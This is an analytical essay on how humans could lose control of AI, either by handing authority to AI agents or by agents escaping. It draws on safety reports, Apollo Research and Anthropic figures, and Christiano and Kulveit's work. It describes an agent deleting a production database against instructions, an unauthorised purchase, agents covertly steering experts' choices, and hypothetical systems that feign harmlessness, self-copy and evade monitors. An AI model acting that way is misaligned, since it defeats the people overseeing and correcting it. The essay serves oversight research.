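# Two accounts of how humans could lose control of AI: handing it over or having it taken

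## What loss of control means and where the two accounts differ

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system or its effects. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a consensus review by a large group of experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Researchers now describe two main ways it could happen. In the delegation account, people grant AI systems more and more authority and eventually cannot take it back. In the escape account, AI agents evade or resist their operators.

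Two recent cases show each process on a small scale. In the first, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, handed work over to its AI. The share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% by the end of September. These figures come from *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), a post by Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models.

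In the other case, from 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped an entire production database, the live data that a running service depends on. It did this without permission, despite explicit instructions not to change anything.

Neither case amounts to loss of control. The Anthropic figures give no reason to think the company couldn't give the work back to its staff, and the coding agent's users regained control easily. But each case is an example of a kind of event that would have to happen on a larger scale or repeatedly for one of the two accounts to come true.

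### Agents, checkpoints and monitors

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a computer or the internet. How much people can do about an agent's mistakes depends largely on its human checkpoints, the points where a person can inspect, correct or stop the work before it continues. An agent that works overnight may have no checkpoint until morning, whereas a chatbot that answers one question at a time has one after every answer.

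Researchers therefore track the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, time horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, which means they more than tripled each year. Longer horizons make it tempting to space checkpoints further apart. Companies can partly compensate with monitors, which are automated systems (usually other AI models) that check agents' activity and flag suspicious cases.

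Much of this happens out of public sight, in what researchers call internal deployment, where a developer uses its own AI agents inside the company, often before release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced future systems to be used this way first, and found hardly any governance of the practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before release, and that outside tests of the finished model could not have caught some of the incidents of 2026.

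Misalignment, the last of the basic terms, is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers or users did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish it from loss of control. They claim that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, and that good enough safety measures may still keep a misaligned system under control. They adopt the viewpoint of one developer looking at one system, and the first claim is safer there than for a company or a country that relies on thousands of agents. Even if each agent does what its own users ask, there could still be nobody able to follow what the agents are doing collectively.

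### How much control people would have to lose

Definitions differ on how serious a failure must be to count as loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a companion to the AI Act, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes the deleted database, since the users could not reliably direct the agent. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses a much stricter definition, limited to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

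The 2026 edition changed the wording, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition now clearly includes cases where people could regain control but only at ruinous cost, which the older wording left open. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy for emergency response on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A footnote in that paper explains that "impossible" need not mean extinction, because it would also cover a future in which humanity survives at the margins with no way to regain control.

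Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to turn this disagreement into a scale. The team, from Apollo Research, went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They rated each for severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence has two parts: stopping the system from doing anything further, and stopping the process it has already set off. (Halting a row of dominoes halfway counts. Standing the fallen ones up again does not.) From this they drew three degrees:

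- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The Replit deletion belongs here. So does a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without asking after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control at all.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
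- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The degrees are based on estimates of economic damage, scored on a logarithmic scale. A loss of *D* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. Deviation covers losses up to about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues took this limit from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted it for inflation. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

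Stix and colleagues disclose that the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore sits on the diagonal of their graph, which in effect shows only one measurement. This is a bigger problem for the delegation account than for the escape account. A gradual handover could be very hard to reverse while costing little, or while making a good deal of money, and a scale based on economic losses cannot represent such a case. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because it was too uncertain for their method, and they list events with high persistence but low severity as a subject for later research.

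The three degrees are therefore useful for describing accidents and attacks, but they are a poor test of whether a handover has gone too far. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes in its survey of the field the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside financial loss and loss of life. That view helps here, because under it even a profitable handover can count as a loss.

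### Passive and active loss of control

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* draws the closest thing to an official distinction between the two accounts. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, and the decisions are then too opaque, complex or fast to oversee meaningfully, or people stop checking them because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. Automation bias, the well-documented habit of relying complacently on a machine's recommendations, encourages this. So does competition, which can lead a company or government to delegate more than it would otherwise choose to. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

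The 2025 edition draws this distinction but devotes most of its discussion to the active kind, explaining that researchers discuss it more. The 2026 edition moves the passive kind into a footnote that refers readers to a section on human autonomy. According to its main text, loss of control requires an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Its conclusion that, as of February 2026, AI systems could not yet bring about loss of control therefore applies only to the active kind. Uuk and colleagues likewise exclude passive and delegated routes from their review of 19 empirical studies.

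The reviewers' focus on escape is reasonable, because it is much easier to test whether a model will disable a simulated monitor than whether a civil service has forgotten how to work without AI. But anyone who weighs the two accounts by counting studies will find more on escape, partly because that is what the reviewers looked for.

### The whimper and the bang

The idea that humans could lose control of AI in two different ways predates these reports. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow failure ("going out with a whimper") and a sudden one ("going out with a bang"). He meant them to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

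The slow failure starts because trial and error works well on goals people can measure quickly but badly on the ones they care about. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap as companies, investors, police forces and legislatures adopt systems that increasingly optimise measurable proxies for their goals. For a while, people notice the distortions and correct them. As the systems become more complex, these corrections get too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people automate them too, and the automated process again optimises something easy to measure. People do get richer for some time. Christiano thought there might be no single moment when a consensus formed that things had gone wrong. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later developed a society-wide account of this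 kind, called gradual disempowerment.

The sudden failure also requires AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would do well in training because good performance helps them gain influence, and tests that reward seeming harmless would reward them too. Early on, they make themselves useful and look harmless. Then, during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, the failures cascade, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. In a bloodless variant, military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored.

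In this second story, people have already put AI systems in charge of much of the economy, the police and the army, so the systems don't quite have to break out. Christiano's "whimper" creates the conditions for his "bang", so anyone who sees the two accounts as strict rivals can't easily trace them back to his post.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction but divides the risks differently. Her decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her accumulative hypothesis concerns smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse. She compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but not in total. In her worked example, set in 2040, the disruptions are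 manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic upheaval and the erosion of rights.

Much of that damage comes from people who misuse AI, such as cybercriminals and propagandists, and it can happen without anyone delegating authority to AI or any agent escaping. So the accumulative hypothesis only partly overlaps with the delegation account. Kasirzadeh classifies catastrophes by how the damage builds up, while the delegation and escape accounts classify them by how AI systems come to hold power.

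### Granted or taken

The two accounts differ mainly in whether people granted the authority or the agent took it. Stix and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction when they describe how society could become vulnerable. On a human-led route, people give a capable system wide permissions in a critical setting because they make bad assumptions, are willing to take risks or fear falling behind. On an AI-led route, the system gets around its limits and acquires access that nobody meant it to have.

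Formal permission doesn't always settle whether control was handed over or taken. Stix and colleagues also warn that an advanced system might manipulate a poorly informed user into formally granting it more access. A further test is whether the operators would object if they saw what was happening. The manipulated user would, and so would the owners of the deleted database, but Anthropic evidently does not object to Claude's share of its research. A handover can go ahead in full view of the operators, whereas an escape depends on them not seeing what is happening or being unable to act on it.

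The question has to be about each step, though, rather than where the steps lead. People in Christiano's slow failure might well be appalled by the end state if they could understand it, yet still approve each new system on its merits. It also matters whose objection counts. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* raises the possibility that one motivated person could instruct a capable system to resist all interference and ignore any later requests, including that person's own. Everyone except that person would object. The report classifies this as active loss of control, but by the test of who granted the authority, it is a handover that one person makes on everyone's behalf.

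Both accounts describe a loss of control only when people have no way, or almost none, to reverse what has happened, but they differ on why. After a handover, people can't reverse it because the staff who knew how to do the work have gone, or because a rival would pull ahead. After an escape, they can't because the agent hides, copies itself or fights back. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that intermediate outcomes are unstable, because people who still have fairly well-aligned AI will use it to repair the damage, while people who have lost the power to reverse things will go on to lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, reversibility matters more than how much authority AI systems hold at any given moment.

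A handover of control could also happen quickly. Christiano's labels suggest that handovers are gradual and escapes are sudden, but he partly took this back in the same comments. He expected dangerous AI to arrive during a period of very rapid change, so the slow failure might look quite brief to an onlooker, with perhaps a year between things going badly wrong and an open takeover. The Anthropic figures are a milder example, since they rose from under 1% to 26% in about eight months without any rebellion.

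Escapes can be slow. Stix and colleagues use the term "suspended loss of control" for situations such as one where an AI system is accumulating resources but has not yet done any visible harm. If an agent copied itself to an outside server and then spent two years quietly renting more computers, its operators would have lost control of it on the first day, however long it took anyone to notice.

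## How an organisation hands control to its AI agents

Much of the evidence on how organisations hand control to AI agents comes from AI companies, which hand over more of their own work than most organisations do and some of which publish figures on it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026) divide this process, which they call "handoff", into three stages. Agents first take over the work, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions about what to do and whether to go ahead. They define handoff as complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any part of the process. They cite company forecasts that this will happen in 2027 or 2028.

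The stages overlap, and a company could in principle stop at any of them. The same sequence could happen in a bank or a ministry. AI companies differ mainly because a misaligned agent there could shape later models.

### Agents take over the work

Anthropic grades its own progress through the first stage. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level AI "collaborates", meaning that agents do large parts of a task under close direction while people make the decisions and join the parts together. At the fifth level AI "leads". Agents then do most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. By August 2026, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached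 the fourth level or higher. The 26% that Claude led, up from under 1% in February, was the part at the fifth level, and Claude ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. (Hobbhahn's post dates the 26% to the end of September, but Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, had already reported it on 17 September.)

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of each the AI did, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Because Claude was assessing its own share of the work, I would trust the direction of the trend more than the exact percentage.

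The share of tasks above a threshold can also rise faster than the underlying quantity. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them above it at the same time. The jump since February therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff gave up 26 times as much authority in six months.

Other figures measure effort. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In November, OpenAI's research organisation reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These ratios show how much agents work but reveal very little about how much authority they have, since an agent that works for six hours under constant correction has less freedom than one that works alone for an hour.

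The length of the tasks people entrust to agents matters more for control. Suppose agents do 400 hours of work, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and people check it only at the end of each task. There would be 400 checks with one-hour tasks, 50 with eight-hour tasks and 10 with forty-hour tasks. If each check takes 15 minutes, total review time falls from 100 hours to 12.5 and then to 2.5. With forty-hour tasks, a reviewer could restore the original 100 hours by making each check ten hours long, but an early mistake might still have nearly forty hours' worth of work built on it before anyone looks.

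Longer time horizons make such tasks feasible, but they don't determine how long a task people will entrust to an agent. The evaluation group METR measures horizons by how long tasks take human programmers. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took them about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. An agent may finish the same task much sooner, so its horizon isn't a measure of how long it runs unattended. A manager who can't tolerate a 50% failure rate will assign tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, while one who can easily discard failed work may assign longer ones.

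People can choose where to put checkpoints. They can stop an agent every hour during a long task, or string short tasks together and check the work only at the end. The second option is risky if the agent is unreliable. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task and failures are independent, it will complete five tasks in a row only about 3% of the time.

A long gap between checkpoints can be harmless if nothing irreversible happens during it. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) let Google's model work unsupervised for 11 hours, looking for ways to speed up a software toolkit. They then reviewed its proposals, shipped two optimisations and rejected four. That agent's changes needed human approval, whereas Replit's agent could delete live data before anyone could object.

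### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

Once agents do most of the work quickly, the people who check it set the pace. Pistillo and colleagues explain the resulting pressure with Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

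1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, of which 20 are human review. Agents take over the other 80 hours of work and finish it ten times faster, in 8 hours. The cycle now takes 28 hours, so the company works about 3.6 times faster rather than ten times. Review's share of the cycle rises from 20% to 71%. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't bring the total below 20 hours.

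Review now takes up a larger share of each cycle, though nobody in this example has become less careful. Halving the review would have shortened the original cycle by 10%, but would shorten the new one by 36%. A company that dropped review would need only 8 hours per cycle, and would complete three and a half cycles in the time a rival that kept it completed one. That gain in speed is hard to resist if, as Anthropic expects, an early advantage in AI could compound into a lasting lead.

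The example leaves out delays in real AI research that agents can't shorten. If 30 of the 80 hours were spent waiting for training runs, the cycle would take 55 hours and review would fill 36% of it, so cutting review would be less attractive. On the other hand, the example holds review at 20 hours, whereas faster agents usually produce more for people to read.

Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. When Claude helped rewrite one of the company's main programming interfaces in Rust, a week of AI coding was followed by months of verification, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That figure overstates the delay if one employee runs several sessions at once. Still, Anthropic did carry out the verification, which shows that a company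 can resist pressure to cut review.

A less drastic option than cutting review is to hand it to AI as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they are merged. A retrospective test showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review. But it would have missed the other two thirds, which is a good reason not to let it replace the engineers.

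Agents also help review new models. They generate test data and summarise evaluation results, so staff who assess a model may start from another model's account of it.

### How much agent activity reaches a human reviewer

People do little of the checking for misconduct themselves, according to companies' figures on their monitors. At Anthropic, one monitor examines actions before agents take them. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 actions, according to IT之家. A second monitor checks transcripts of finished work and flags roughly 100,000 a week. After further AI filtering and summarising, about 50 of those reach human safety reviewers.

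One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review 0.0001% or less.

That percentage covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Engineers who direct their own agents and approve the resulting code also review AI work, but the 50 transcripts don't include their reviews. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that staff review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, which a reader could easily mistake for a figure on all human review.

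For OpenAI, the same team estimates that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) went to people for review. This matches IT Brief UK's report that about 1,000 conversations, out of tens of millions of trajectories, triggered moderate alerts from the company's monitor in five months. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The figures cover coding agents, and OpenAI says its monitoring covers most, but not all, of the settings where it deploys its models.

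A low escalation rate could mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI has some evidence for the first explanation, since its monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. But employees would also miss well-hidden misconduct.

Humans review so few transcripts that random sampling would rarely find uncommon misconduct. Suppose that one transcript in a million at Anthropic recorded serious misconduct. That would be 50 to 100 cases a week, but a random weekly sample of 50 transcripts would include one only about once in 20,000 weeks. Reviewers have a realistic chance of finding such cases only if the monitors flag the right transcripts and the AI summaries preserve what was wrong with them. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps.

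### Why the remaining reviewers catch less

Keeping people in the process helps only if they can still spot mistakes. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They connect decades of research on automation to newer experience with agents.

The first difficulty is that an agent produces reasoning, plans, tool calls, messages to other agents and finished output, often faster than anyone can read it. Its user has to follow all this while trying to get a job done. After many requests for permission, people start approving without paying much attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything their agents produce would take even Anthropic's non-technical employees half their working week. Employees respond by building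 tools that make the agents' work easier to follow. This is sensible, but it means they increasingly supervise a condensed version of events. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Experienced developers take shortcuts too. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, they treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a fault, which is when a human reviewer would have been most useful.

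*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents produce more output than people can review. This condition can persist for a long time before a failure gets through and reveals it. Until then, the organisation would have a full set of approvals on file and little reason to suspect a problem.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so become less able to step in when a machine fails. The machine handles the routine cases that used to keep people competent and leaves them the rare, difficult ones. People who learn a job with agents from the start may never acquire the skill. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, described days when everything breaks and "I realize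 I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Hiring could make this worse. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical posts make up a smaller share of Anthropic's recruitment than before. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical knowledge. This makes sense for a company whose agents do the junior work, but senior engineers generally learned to judge code by writing a lot of it, and it isn't clear how their replacements will learn to do this.

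Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour agents whose output is easy to approve, and the next round of reviewers will find even less to make them stop and think. This could happen without any agent intending it. The loop would be weaker where developers check approvals against an independent measure of quality.

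They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. This explains why adapting would be hard, but doesn't establish that people will fail to do so. Part of the evidence for lasting harm comes from developers' own accounts, and part from a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite a different task from supervising agents at work.

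Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and still need someone alert enough to read them. The evidence that reviewers tire and take shortcuts seems stronger to date than the evidence that they permanently lose skill. Fatigue may be enough to lead to a handover, though, because a company that finds its human reviewers adding little has one more reason to stop using them.

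### Agents begin to shape decisions

The third stage has two parts. Direction-setting means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or reducing the monitoring of agents.

AI agents have begun to set the direction of some work. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents decided how to pursue it. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. Anthropic cautions that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

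Authorisation has moved much less. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior staff still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their report. The 26% figure measures work in which people still supervise and approve the results. The rise to 26% therefore can't support the inference in their summary that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. It suggests a weaker and more plausible claim, that agents are making more of the small decisions along the way.

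It is unclear how long people will keep making the larger decisions. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but has not specified which ones. Supervision also gets harder as the decisions become more abstract. People can check faster code by timing it, but if they let agents set research priorities, they may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why.

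People can also keep the right to decide while losing most of their influence over the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Someone who relies on a subordinate to prepare the options tends to approve what the subordinate recommends. An executive who receives a well-argued proposal from an agent and has no time to examine the alternatives is in the same position.

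*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), an Anthropic study by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, examined how agents influence experts' judgement calls in research. Each participant worked with an agent that had a covert assignment to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

This striking result bears directly on whether human approval is a real safeguard, but its size is hard to interpret because Pistillo and colleagues give no baseline. The agents changed a great many decisions if participants would have chosen the favoured option half the time without any nudge, but few if they would have chosen it 80% of the time anyway. The trial also concerned judgement calls, on which experts can reasonably disagree, so people might be harder to steer towards an option that is plainly wrong.

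Even experts can be misled by the tools and information they use. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. In another experiment, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, but the students admitted the influence and the agents mostly denied it. An organisation that asks its experts whether an AI recommendation affected them may therefore get a sincere but mistaken answer.

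But advice doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 572 participants made a donation decision about how to split real lottery money. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed what they did with the money.

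Differences between the two experiments might explain the gap. Most people have their own views about giving money away, while a research decision may depend on details that the agent knows better than its user. The donation experiment also involved no hidden agenda, and participants who received advice stated a preference before the conversation began. Mitchell and colleagues recommend stating a preference first as a protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An executive who wrote down a view before opening the agent's proposal might be harder to steer than the 86% suggests.

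### What people still decide

Google's figures from October 2026 show a more limited handover. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated with humans still involved.

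Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things. Google counted code changes in which a person played some part, while Anthropic counted research tasks in which Claude did most of the work. People also supervise and approve those research tasks, so many of them might well meet Google's criterion for human involvement. Either company could report heavy human involvement or rapid automation, depending on which measure it chose.

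An outside assessment of Anthropic by METR also found people at the centre of the most important work. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI. But the gain came mainly from AI that helped researchers, according to a summary by Globaia, and AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

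So people at these companies still choose the main research questions, reject some of what agents produce and make the largest decisions. But none of the figures measures whether they could take back the rest of the work. A company might have an engineer approve every code change and still have too few people who could write the code themselves. It could find out by having staff regularly do their jobs without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to preserve skills. Amdahl's law applies here too, since each hour of work without AI means giving up more output as the agents get faster.

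## How control could be handed over across a whole society

A company that hands too much work to its AI agents still answers to customers, regulators and courts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if those outsiders handed their own work to AI at the same time. They conclude that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system trying to seize power.

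They build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because institutions can't run without human work and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.
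3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive media, and AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for example, and use the influence to obtain laws that make it wealthier.
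6. If the economy, culture and the state all drift in the same direction, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which earlier technologies don't test well. The power loom and the calculator each took over a narrow task and left people free to move into more complex work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become able to do the complex work too.

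### From wages to political power

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending was around 70% of GDP. Most people have money to spend because they do useful work, and companies prosper by making what those people want. If AI does the work instead, most households no longer get money from wages, and companies have less reason to cater to them.

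Competition would push companies to hand work over to AI even if their managers disliked the result. An AI system costs little to copy, works all night and incurs no payroll taxes. Employers and students might also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would leave fewer people able to do the work and make automation even more attractive.

AI could increase a government's revenue while making it less dependent on taxes from workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits, and the government taxes both at 25%. It collects 25 units, 15 of them from wages. Now suppose AI triples output to 300 while the wage share falls to 10%. Wages drop to 30 and profits rise to 270. At the same tax rate, the government collects 75 units, but only 7.5 come from wages. Its revenue has tripled, although workers earn half as much. If all workers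 stopped paying tax, the government would lose 10% of its revenue, compared with 60% before.

This government could easily afford to help. Workers' income after tax has fallen from 45 units to 22.5, and making up the difference would take 30% of the government's revenue. But the workers would then depend for half their income on a state that hardly depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution fixes the economic problem by making people rely more on the government's goodwill, just as the government loses a practical reason to show it. Workers would rely less on that goodwill if they owned a substantial share of the companies that earn the profits.

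The next link, from tax revenue to political rights, has some historical support. Charles Tilly and other scholars have argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Political scientists have also found that "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, tend to be less answerable to their people. But the source of revenue isn't the only factor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

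An automated state could need its people even less than any oil state does, because oil states still need people to staff their police and armies. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these restraints and help governments predict and suppress unrest.

The first and last steps in this chain are predictions. Historians have observed that states depend on their citizens and that some become less responsive to them when that dependence weakens. But the long-run figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite show a stable labour share of income, so they can't show what would happen to political rights if AI made that share collapse.

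### How culture could drift too

Kulveit and colleagues make an evolutionary argument about culture. Ideas and customs compete, and some spread despite doing harm. Until now they have needed people to pass them on, so a belief that destroyed its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems create, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms.

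They give one small example that has already happened. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and some of this material entered the training data of later models. People could then bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models with a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and developers now usually train their models to avoid this behaviour, which suggests that people can still correct such drift when they notice it.

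Culture also affects the other two institutions. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to persuade voters that voters benefit from the change.

### Why obedient AI is enough

A society could hand over control even if every AI system does what its user wants. For example, a retailer might ask its AI to find the cheapest supplier and end up buying from a fully automated company. A ministry might ask for a draft regulation and adopt rules that few of its staff understand, and a voter might ask which party to support and rely on a summary. Repeated across a country for years, these choices could leave people with little influence.

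Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend, because the incentives to hand over control come from companies that want profits, states that want to keep up with their rivals, and people who want cheaper or more pleasant services.

People might also be doing well while control was being handed over. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-driven demand for land and energy makes necessities unaffordable for them. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, voters' pay would rise during the years when it would be easiest to change course.

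### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story leaves out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In such scenarios, he argues, feedback only makes things worse, the public is passive, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and regulate them in different ways.

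His term "social singularity" describes a point at which people react to the mere expectation of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. With AI the effect could work the other way, because if many people believe they are about to lose power, they might act to prevent it.

Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, attacked machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also cites the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI. A strike puts pressure on employers because they need their workers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance therefore looks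 most promising early, before AI is good enough to replace workers.

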